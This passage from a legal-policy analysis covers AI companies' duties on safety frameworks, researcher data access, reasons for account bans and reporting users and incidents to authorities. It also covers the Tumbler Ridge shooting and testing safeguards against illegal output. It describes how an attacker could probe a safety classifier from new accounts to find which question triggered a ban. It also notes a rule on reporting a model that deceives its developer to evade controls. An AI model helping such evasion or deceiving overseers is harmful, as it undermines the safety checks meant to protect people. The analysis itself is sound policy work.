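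SB 53 also gives companies a reason other than security to be vague. A large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, so every precise promise increases its legal risk. A promise to retest a model after every 10% increase in computing power is much easier to break than a promise to retest "at appropriate trigger points." New York's requirement of detail may reduce this problem if the new office enforces it.

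Besides this document, OpenAI publishes a *Preparedness Framework* and *system cards* for major models, which report test results at greater length. California officials receive regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that OpenAI uses internally, but not a fuller version of the published framework.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers obtain data from designated services, so they don't have to rely only on what companies choose to report. *Vetted researchers* can request data that is not public, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or whether the company's measures against them work. The regulator in the company's home country, which is Ireland for OpenAI, checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data safe. They must also commit to publishing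 their results free of charge. A simpler route, open to non-profit groups, requires no such vetting but covers only data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

A company cannot refuse a vetted request outright, but it has 15 days to ask the regulator to change it. It may do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if providing the data would seriously endanger the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides.

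These grounds do not include public security, although a company may remove text from published reports for that reason. If a researcher requested a sample of ChatGPT's answers about toxins, OpenAI would have to argue that sharing them would endanger its service or its confidential information. It could also argue to the regulator that the request went further than the research required.

The first ground has become more important since AI companies changed their monitoring. When a business keeps its conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, the AI company can truthfully answer that it has no access to them. The same applies to chats that a company has deleted. Designs that protect users' privacy therefore reduce what independent researchers can study.

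### The fine on X

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms of service barred *scraping*, the automated copying of web pages. Researchers who used X's official procedure met obstacles that undermined research into several systemic risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to fix these problems.

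On 15 July 2026 the EU announced that it had accepted measures X proposed to correct infringements that led to the fine (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it. In September the US government applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A judgment could clarify how much scraping a company has to tolerate.

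The case is relevant to ChatGPT because OpenAI's terms have long banned users from automatically extracting its output. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's answers count as publicly accessible, since each answer appears only to the person who asked, but anybody can ask. A researcher who sends the same 10,000 questions every week sees no other user's data, so OpenAI could not object on privacy grounds. If the Commission decides that such answers are public, a ban on automated questions would look much like X's ban on scraping.

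### What a researcher could request from ChatGPT

Once OpenAI's heavier duties begin, by January 2027, researchers will be able to use Article 40. Vermeulen and Lemoine give a useful precedent. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm the diversity of the media by reducing visits to news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could cover:

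- how often ChatGPT cites each news site, by country and language;
- how often its answers about illness rely on official health sources;
- a sample of its answers about an election, to measure how many are wrong;
- its own tests of whether a change to the search function reduced errors.

These requests fit the designation because they concern search. Data for a study of whether teenagers become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT would be harder to obtain, because the researcher would first have to show that the chat is a related system. Tests of whether the model can help make biological weapons are even less related to search, so researchers will probably learn more about them from system cards than through Article 40.

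Researchers could use the simpler route to examine the directory of custom GPTs. They would not need Article 40 to study ChatGPT's advertisements, because OpenAI must put those in a public archive.

### Sharing chats without exposing users

Chats are much more sensitive than posts on X because users did not publish them. Suppose a Portuguese researcher wants to know how often ChatGPT gave voters wrong information in the month before an election. The least intrusive method is for her to ask ChatGPT questions herself, which exposes nobody's chats, but real voters may ask different questions.

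She could also write a precise definition of an error and have software apply it to real chats inside OpenAI's systems, so that only the totals leave. OpenAI should withhold very small totals, since a report of two chats from one village might identify the people who wrote them. She would have to check the software's accuracy, which requires somebody to read at least some of the chats.

A random sample can be small. If she read 2,000 election chats and found errors in 60, she could estimate the error rate at 3%, plus or minus about 0.75 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000)). She would need far fewer chats than the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce in the New York Times lawsuit. Removing names does not make chats anonymous, so OpenAI could also let her read the sample only in a secure system that prevents copying.

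Small samples usually miss rare harms. If one chat in 100,000 encouraged a user to harm himself, a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly contain no such case, and finding 20 cases would take about 2 million chats. Software would have to search them first, which again means scanning everybody's conversations, this time for research. Users could volunteer their chats, but people who have had a disturbing conversation may be more or less willing to do so than others, which would distort the result.

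The GDPR is less of an obstacle here than it is for safety monitoring. A regulator's request under Article 40 binds OpenAI under EU law and specifies the data and the purpose, so OpenAI should be able to rely on a legal obligation as its legal basis. The researcher still needs her own legal basis, and an exception under Article 9 for any health or political data in the chats. She would certainly need that exception for the election study, because voters' questions often reveal their political opinions.

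## Must a user who is flagged or banned be told why?

In the EU, a company that bans a user usually has to give reasons. How much detail it must give depends on whether its chatbot counts as a hosting service and on how it reached the decision. British law requires less. Neither the EU nor Britain has a rule that expressly lets an AI company withhold reasons because they might help somebody evade its safety systems.

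Suppose a chemistry student in Leipzig is revising for an exam on organophosphates, a family of compounds that includes both farm pesticides and nerve agents. Over nine days he asks a chatbot 40 questions about how they affect the body, how quickly they break down and how easily they evaporate. A safety classifier flags the questions as likely weapons research, and a reviewer agrees after a few minutes. The company suspends his account and tells him by email only that its policies do not permit his activity. He loses two years of saved notes and does not know which chats led to the suspension.

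### Does the DSA entitle him to reasons?

Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services to send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they suspend an account because information from the user is illegal or breaks their terms. According to the text in Prighter's *Statement of reasons*, the user must receive the statement by the day the suspension starts. It must give the facts behind the decision, which term the information broke and why, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. There are exceptions for deceptive bulk advertising, users whose contact details the company does not know, and orders from the authorities, but none for safety or security.

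If the chatbot is ChatGPT, its designation as a search engine does not settle whether the student is owed reasons, because Article 17 binds hosting services. Husovec's *Fair Moderation Process* (2024) explains that if search engines count as hosts, they owe reasons to the websites they remove from their results. That would help a news publisher but not a person who types in questions. The student has to rely on Lorente and Gardhouse's argument that ChatGPT hosts the prompts it stores for its users. If they are right, Article 17 covers his suspension, since his prompts are the information that allegedly broke the terms.

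The company could reply that it suspended the user for what he was trying to do, not for anything it stored. This reply is weak because Husovec reads the DSA's rules on content as covering users' behaviour too.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT chats as well as search, and it classifies even warnings to users as suspensions of the service. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, which its overview does not specify. Anthropic might therefore tell a student it suspended over a private chat that the DSA does not apply.

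If the chatbot is not a host, a user who is flagged or banned can still rely on Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to every intermediary service. The company must explain in its terms how it moderates content, including by algorithm, and must apply those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. But Article 14 does not entitle the user to an explanation of their own case.

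#### The complaints system

According to Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, Article 20 would let him complain free of charge for at least six months. The company would have to reverse a mistaken suspension without undue delay and give reasons for its decision on his complaint. Qualified staff would have to supervise that decision, so software alone could not reject the complaint. He could then go to an independent dispute settlement body.

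However, Article 20 binds only online platforms, and his chat was private. If he had published a custom GPT and OpenAI had removed it, the article would probably apply. He might also argue that suspending his whole account shut him out of the public directory of GPTs, which is a platform, but OpenAI would answer that the suspension was unrelated to the directory. No court has ruled on such a case. OpenAI's report mentions complaints under Article 20, but only for "certain moderation decisions".

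An outside appeal may achieve little even where the user has a right to one. The Appeals Centre, an independent body that hears such appeals, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needs to review the decision. An AI company would probably be even more reluctant to share material about nerve agents with an outside body.

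### If he studied in Leeds

The OSA requires services to run easy-to-use complaints procedures, but the complaints they must handle do not include the student's. A search service must consider complaints about illegal results and complaints from website owners whose pages it has demoted. A user-to-user service must also consider complaints from users it has banned for content it considers illegal. The student's questions were lawful, and the company suspended him under its own policy.

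User-to-user services must also state in their terms that users can sue for breach of contract if the service bans them in violation of those terms. A lawsuit over a chatbot subscription would rarely be worth the cost.

He would have stronger rights under the UK GDPR. The 2025 reforms let companies automate more decisions, but a company that automates a significant decision must still inform the person, let him respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if he asks.

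### What the GDPR lets him find out

In Germany the student can request his data under Article 15 of the GDPR, whether or not the DSA applies. The company must normally send a copy within a month, and it should include his chats, the score and the reviewer's note. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A reviewer's note that the student "appears to be researching nerve agents" is very similar to such a comment.

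A suspension does not cancel these rights, as the EDPB noted in the 2025 version of its guidelines when discussing platforms that suspend abusive users. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page, banned users can export their data themselves, but the company may restrict the export depending on the violation. Withholding an answer that contains dangerous instructions could be justified, since the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. It is much harder to justify withholding the student's own questions, which he already knows.

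#### SCHUFA: who made the decision?

Flagged or banned users may have a right to more than a copy of their data if software effectively made the decision. The case behind the 2023 ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores (C-634/21) began when a woman was refused a loan and asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

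The Court rejected that argument for scores that lenders rely on heavily. Accepting it could have left the woman without an explanation. The lender would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not refused the loan.

If the reviewer simply accepted the classifier's score, Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies to the student's suspension too. A company that relied on the article's exception for contracts would have to let him speak to a human, give his side and contest the decision.

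#### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The explanation had to describe the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would be enough. Showing how different data about her would have changed the result might be acceptable.

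The Court also held that a country may not have a blanket rule against explanations that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a detail is secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

A company whose staff review flags carefully may owe a flagged user less explanation under the GDPR than one whose staff do not. The GDPR's duty to explain the logic behind a decision is clear only for automated decisions, so it may not apply once a competent reviewer has made her own decision. Article 17 of the DSA therefore matters more, because it requires reasons whether a person or software made the decision.

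### What suspended users hear now

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) page says the company "may notify you with details and reasons", but "may" is too weak where Article 17 applies. A separate OpenAI help page lists general grounds for deactivation, such as scams, sexual content and shared accounts. Suspended users can appeal through a link in their email or a form. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 says that trained staff usually judged violations that could lead to termination, and that a person reviewed appeals.

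Some users describe a much more limited process. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan wrote that the notice he received in March 2026 named no policy, and that OpenAI rejected his appeal within a day and refused to consider another. *Account Deactivated*, a post from summer 2026, also describes an appeal that failed without explanation. Nobody has verified these reports, and EU law would not protect the developer, but both notices resemble the student's.

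Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out an appeal form. It publishes totals every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table combines that page with its 2025 edition, Anthropic's January figures and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
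| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or may have reviewed appeals more generously. The totals also cover violations unrelated to safety, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so they do not show how often Anthropic wrongly suspends people over chemistry questions.

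Social media companies and other platforms reverse far more of the decisions that users contest. According to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, they overturned 30% of 165 million decisions. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals*, a personal analysis of official data, gives a figure of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, counting only complaints with a published outcome. Many of these complaints concern single posts, which are easier to restore than accounts, but vague notices could also explain part of the difference. A user who knows why a platform removed his post can argue that it was satire, but the student does not know which of his questions are in dispute, so he cannot explain them.

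### Does a precise reason help the next attacker?

Companies have a serious argument for being vague, because a reason precise enough to help the student would also help someone who really wants a nerve agent. If the notice identified question 31 as what raised the score, an attacker would rephrase that question.

How much secrecy helps depends on what triggered the flag. If a single question did, an attacker could identify it without any explanation. He could ask half of the 40 questions from a new account, see whether the company suspends it, and keep halving the list, which would take at most six tests. If the classifier reacted to a combination of questions, these tests would reveal much less, and a notice describing the combination would help him far more. The explanation that *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests, showing which different data would have changed the result, is risky for the same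 reason. If the company wrote "We would not have suspended you without the questions about evaporation," he would know which questions to leave out.

Vagueness also has a cost, which falls mostly on innocent people if most flags are false alarms, as they are likely to be.

#### The comparison with banks

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, and the law requires them to stay silent. A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering must report them to a state agency, and EU law forbids the bank to tell the customer. In Britain, "tipping off" a customer can lead to two years in prison. EU law also requires member states to restrict customers' right to access their data where this is necessary to protect such investigations.

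AI companies cannot simply adopt this ban, which legislators wrote for banks. The GDPR allows restrictions on the right of access for public security only through legislation. The AI Act contains no such restriction, so an AI company that wants to say nothing at all lacks legal permission to do so.

Silence about a money laundering report also serves a different purpose, which is to protect an investigation that the authorities may be running. A company that has suspended a student has no investigation to protect unless it has also reported him. Even banks do not have a general right to be vague. Since April 2026, British rules have required them to give a specific explanation when they close new payment accounts, unless doing so would break the law on tipping off.

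Under the DSA, a company can give users reasons and still protect its safety systems, so the two aims are in tension but do not directly conflict. A statement of reasons has to be only "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and the danger of helping an attacker is one such circumstance. Article 17 requires the company to disclose the facts behind its decision, the rule it applied and its use of automation, but does not mention scores or thresholds.

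### A notice the company could send

A lawful notice to the student might read:

> We suspended your account today because your conversations between 3 and 11 May about the toxicity and evaporation of organophosphates appeared to seek help with chemical weapons, which our usage policy forbids. An automated system found the conversations, and a member of staff reviewed them and made the decision. Students and researchers often have good reasons to ask about this subject. If you did, you have six months to tell us why, and proof of your course would help. A colleague with training in chemistry, who took no part in the first decision, will reply with reasons within 14 days. You can still download your chats, and you can also complain to your data protection authority or go to court.

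The first paragraph covers the facts, the rule and the automation, and the others explain how he can challenge the decision. If the DSA's platform rules apply, the notice should also mention the independent dispute bodies. The 14 days and the chemist go beyond what the law requires.

The notice omits the score, the threshold, the weight of each question and any signals from other accounts. An attacker who received it would learn that the company had noticed his questions about nerve agents, which he could have guessed from the suspension. He would also learn that proof of study might restore his account, but forging a university record is harder than rephrasing a question. Naming a condition that is hard to fake is the safest way to use the Court's idea of showing what would have changed the result.

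The company could shorten the notice if the reviewer found strong signs of a real plot, or if the police lawfully asked it to stay silent. The company could also avoid much of the harm by blocking only answers about toxic chemicals while it checks, so that the student keeps access to his notes and the rest of the service.

A user who still wants to know exactly what triggered the classifier can ask the data protection authority. *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned trade secrets, not safety, but the same procedure would suit this case. The company would show the rule to the authority in confidence, and the authority would decide how much of it the user may see.

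## When must a company report a user or an incident to the authorities?

A company may have to report a dangerous user, or a failure of its model or its security. The law is strict about users who share child abuse material, but it has large gaps for users who seem to be planning violence. Incident reports have fixed deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

### Threats to life

The EU's main reporting duty is in Article 18 of the DSA. It applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a past, ongoing or likely crime threatening somebody's life or safety. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol. Recital 56 explains that the relevant information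 includes what the police need to identify and locate the user.

The DSA's duty to report, like its duty to give reasons for a ban, binds only hosting services. It applies to a private chat only if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that ChatGPT hosts the prompts it stores. If they are wrong, the DSA does not require OpenAI to report a user who describes a planned murder.

Where Article 18 applies, its threshold is fairly low, because a suspicion is enough and the crime need not be imminent. A company that suspended the chemistry student in Leipzig because it believed he was preparing a nerve agent would struggle to explain why it had not also told the German police. If the reviewer was too unsure to call the police, the company should ask whether the evidence justified a suspension.

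Article 18 does not define when a company "becomes aware". A classifier's score is weak evidence when nearly all flags are false, so it probably does not make the company aware. Once an employee has read the conversation, the company is plainly aware of it. Under the new monitoring systems for business customers, the AI company's staff cannot read the conversations, so in practice the customer's security team decides whether to call the police.

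Some national criminal laws also require reports. In Germany, failing to report a planned murder is a crime for anyone who credibly learns of it in time to prevent it. Britain has a similar offence for information about terrorism. Neither Britain nor the United States has a general duty to report a user who may become violent. American law allows but does not require a provider to disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes this necessary.

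### Child sexual abuse

The rules on child abuse material are much clearer. Under US federal law, an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex. The largest providers risk a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

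OpenAI reports any user attempt to upload child sexual abuse material, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). To detect it, the company uses a classifier from the non-profit Thorn and blocklists from partners such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation.

The OSA requires user-to-user and search services to report the child sexual exploitation content they detect to Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), and regulations are to set the details. A foreign company must report only content linked to the UK, and it need not also report to the NCA if it already has arrangements to report to a body abroad, such as NCMEC. The duty does not clearly cover an image that a chatbot generates privately for one user, but ministers can extend it to such images under a power Parliament gave them in April 2026.

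A legal duty to report threats of violence is much harder to write than a duty to report illegal images. Reviewers can usually recognise an illegal image by looking at it, but to assess a threat they have to guess what a person will do.

### When the GDPR permits a voluntary report

If Article 18 applies, the company's legal basis for telling the police is its legal obligation. Without such an obligation, it has two main options.

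The first possible legal basis is legitimate interests. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security and sending the relevant data to the authorities in individual cases. The 2023 judgment against Meta does not rule this out, because the company comes across a single threat while protecting its own service, rather than collecting data to help the police.

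The second is protecting someone's vital interests, which suits an emergency. Under the GDPR's preamble, this is a fallback when the person being protected is not the one whose data the company shares.

Health data is harder to share. The vital interests exception in Article 9 applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a user who is planning an attack is usually able to consent but unwilling to. Article 10 also restricts the use of data about criminal offences unless national law authorises it. German and Irish law let companies reuse personal data to prevent threats to public security, but these provisions do not remove every restriction on health data. The safest report therefore contains the threatening messages and the user's contact details, but not two years of conversations about depression, which the company would disclose only if the police made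 a formal request.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

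O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They banned the user but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite its system for catching banned users who return.

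Other claims remain in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company's leaders had overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP, Canada's federal police force, also serves the town.

There is evidence for and against that assertion. The police had been called to the family's home several times over the attacker's mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them, so they could have connected a report from OpenAI with that history. But they had not prevented the attack despite what they already knew, and the ban came eight months before it. US prosecutors, who have charged a man with conspiring in the attack, say that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025,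 so the June conversations may not have contained a plan.

The public still cannot read those conversations. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In September, the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

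#### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago". Reviewers now allow for the possibility that a user poses an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised:

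- direct contacts with the Canadian police;
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts;
- regular checks of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria and reported no answer. The date matters because, if the change came before the attack, OpenAI could have rechecked its earlier bans against the new criteria before it happened. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in March that the company would review previously flagged cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to the minister in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

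#### What Canada changed

Canada has not yet changed its law. British Columbia's premier called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police and described OpenAI's new measures as "cold comfort", according to The Logic. The federal government chose disclosure instead. Its Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), introduced on 10 June, contains no duty to report users to the police.

Under the bill, companies would have to publish any criteria they use to decide when to notify the police, and how often they do so. A later review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. In *Everything All At Once* (2026), law professor Michael Geist supports this approach, arguing that compulsory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users. The legal clinic CIPPIC wants rules on what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour,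 and argues that restricting access to chatbots would not provide such rules.

The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The interruption may help a person in despair, but someone set on an attack can close the window.

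*Bill C-34 at a glance*, by the law firm Osler, notes that the bill would not make operators search proactively for harmful content. But in practice, a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses violent intentions unless software checks every message for them. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an opinion piece, argues that fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor conversations and disclose them to the police. The bill does give companies an incentive to monitor, but the incentive to disclose is weaker because the bill penalises a company for hiding its disclosure criteria, not for having strict ones.

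In early December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public hearings left and expected to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). If the bill passes, setting up the new regulator is expected to take 18 months (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

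### How low should the threshold be?

The argument for reporting more users is that few people tell a chatbot the place, weapon and date of an attack, so a company that waits for all three will miss most attackers. The police can check whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour, which the company cannot. A ban without a report can also make matters worse, because the company can no longer monitor the user and nobody else starts to.

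Opponents of a looser reporting standard object that companies would report many more innocent people. In an invented example, 10 of a chatbot's users will go on to attack somebody. Under a strict standard, the company reports 200 users, including 3 of the 10. Under a looser standard, it reports 5,000, including 7 of the 10. The looser standard identifies 4 more attackers but adds 4,800 reports, so only one additional report in 1,200 concerns an attacker.

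Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do next. A discreet check of firearms records does little harm to the other 1,199 people. Sending armed officers to the home of a novelist, or of somebody in a psychotic episode, can do serious harm. In some countries, a report about a user's politics or sexuality would itself put the user in danger. The police also have limited time, and too many weak reports could cause them to miss a strong one.

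A lower reporting threshold may also discourage people who need help from seeking it. Someone frightened by his own violent fantasy may write similar sentences to someone rehearsing an attack, and if he expects a police visit, he may tell nobody. Nobody knows how many people would react this way. Psychotherapists face the same problem, and in many places they handle it with a narrow exception to confidentiality that they explain to patients at the start of treatment.

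The best compromise is probably a lower threshold for human review and a higher one for naming the user. A company could first describe a worrying case to a police contact or an outside clinician without identifying anyone, and hand over the name only if that person found the risk serious. This would be too slow for an emergency, but the Tumbler Ridge case was not one in June 2025. OpenAI's use of outside expertise is a step towards this, although its own staff still decide. OpenAI may also alert a teenager's parents if trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm, and it shares only what parents or emergency services need to protect the child.

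### Reporting an incident

Incident rules cover problems with a model or a company's systems, and they differ in what triggers a report and how quickly it is due.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
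| Code of Practice | The same harms if the model was involved, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
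| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | The data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high |

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, while the Code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. That may be weeks after an attack becomes public.

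#### One attack under every rule

Suppose a thief steals the login of an employee at a shipping firm. Over a weekend he uses the account to get a frontier model to plan and carry out a cyberattack on a Portuguese hospital group, which has to postpone operations for four days and loses €30 million. He also uses a flaw in the chatbot's sharing feature to copy 6,000 of other people's chats. The model's weights are untouched and nobody dies. The AI company establishes all this at 9 a.m. on Monday.

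The GDPR's deadline for reporting the leaked chats is 9 a.m. on Thursday. The company can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. Because some chats contain health data, it must also tell the affected users without undue delay. The GDPR's preamble accepts some delay if early disclosure would hamper a police investigation. The company must report separately to the UK regulator for British users. If a leaked chat came from a business customer's product, the AI company is normally a processor, so it must alert that business, which then makes its own report.

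The attack on the hospitals comes under the Code of Practice. The two-day deadline probably does not apply, because a four-day disruption is serious but not irreversible. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches does apply, so the company should send the AI Office a first report by Saturday. If it later learns that a postponed operation seriously harmed a patient, it should update that report. The chat leak probably needs no separate report to the AI Office, since ordinary software failed and the model was not involved. A company that had not signed the Code would have to work out for itself what "without undue delay" means.

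The company would not have to send a safety report to California or New York. The loss is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and nobody was killed or injured because of stolen weights or a loss of control over a model. The theft of the chats could still trigger the states' ordinary data breach laws.

The company should also report the thief to the Portuguese police. An attack on hospitals can threaten patients' lives, so Article 18 of the DSA requires the report if the company hosts the account's prompts. If the company does not host them, it can rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for reporting.

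The company can meet every deadline, so these duties do not conflict, but it is difficult to organise one investigation that serves all of them. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and an event like this would fall under both. Its framework describes gathering material for regulators from the investigation and remediation of an incident. With deadlines of two to five days, the company must do much of that work before it knows the root cause.

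### What personal data belongs in an incident report

Most incident reports require little information, and those under the GDPR and SB 53 don't require users' names. A GDPR report must give the categories and approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences and the company's response. It can describe the people affected as "about 6,000 users, some of whose chats contain health data". An SB 53 report must give the date, a short plain statement of what happened, why it qualifies as a reportable incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

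A report under the Code of Practice also covers the harm, the victims or affected group, the chain of events and eventually the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. In the example, the company would have to include some of the thief's prompts. Article 55 requires it to report relevant information, so legal obligation is a much stronger basis for processing personal data here than it is for scanning conversations. The company must still respect data minimisation. It can quote only the prompts that directed the attack and remove the names of hospital staff whose passwords the thief stole. It can also refer to him as "account A", since the AI Office, unlike the police, does not normally need his identity.

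SB 53 cannot serve as the legal basis for sending a German user's conversations to California authorities. But the statute requires only a plain summary, so the company can comply without sending them.

### The EU's single reporting portal

European companies have complained for years about having to report the same event several times. A search engine such as ChatGPT may also fall under the NIS2 Directive, which requires an early warning of a significant cybersecurity incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

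In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single reporting portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The proposal is part of a Digital Omnibus on data and cybersecurity, separate from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026. A company would file once, and the portal would forward the report to the right authorities under the GDPR, NIS2 and the EU's rules on financial firms, digital identity and critical services. The proposal would also extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours, and companies would have to notify the data protection authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk.

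The proposal would do little for the company in the example. The portal would not cover Article 55 of the AI Act, so the company would still have to report to the AI Office separately. Reports to the police, Britain and the American states would also stay separate. Companies would start using the portal 18 months after the regulation takes effect, or later if ENISA is not ready. Until then they have to file each report separately, and the 72-hour rule applies until the GDPR amendment starts to apply.

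## How can a company test for illegal output when producing it is a crime?

A company normally tests a safeguard by trying to break it. If the safeguard is meant to block child sexual abuse material, a successful attempt is a crime in many countries, even if the tester wants to protect children. Most companies therefore rely on indirect tests, which give weaker evidence. In 2026 Britain passed a law that could let selected organisations test directly, but ministers do not appear to have made the regulations it depends on.

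Several laws give companies a reason to find out what their models can do, including the OSA's illegal content duties and the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate abuse material. Under rules that Ofcom finalised in November, large platforms would have to detect even previously unseen abuse images in publicly shared content. The rules start in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. None of these laws expressly requires a company to produce an illegal image.

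### What the criminal law forbids

| | Main offences | Does the law cover images of children who do not exist? | Existing room for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Making an indecent photograph or realistic computer image of a child (up to 10 years in prison); possessing one (5 years); possessing certain drawings and other non-photographic images (3 years) | Yes | Defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom |
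| EU | Producing or possessing child abuse material, under a 2011 directive that each country turns into its own criminal law | Yes, if the images are realistic | Each country may create a defence |
| US | Producing, distributing or possessing child abuse images; separate offences for obscene images | Only some | A narrow defence for possessing one or two images |

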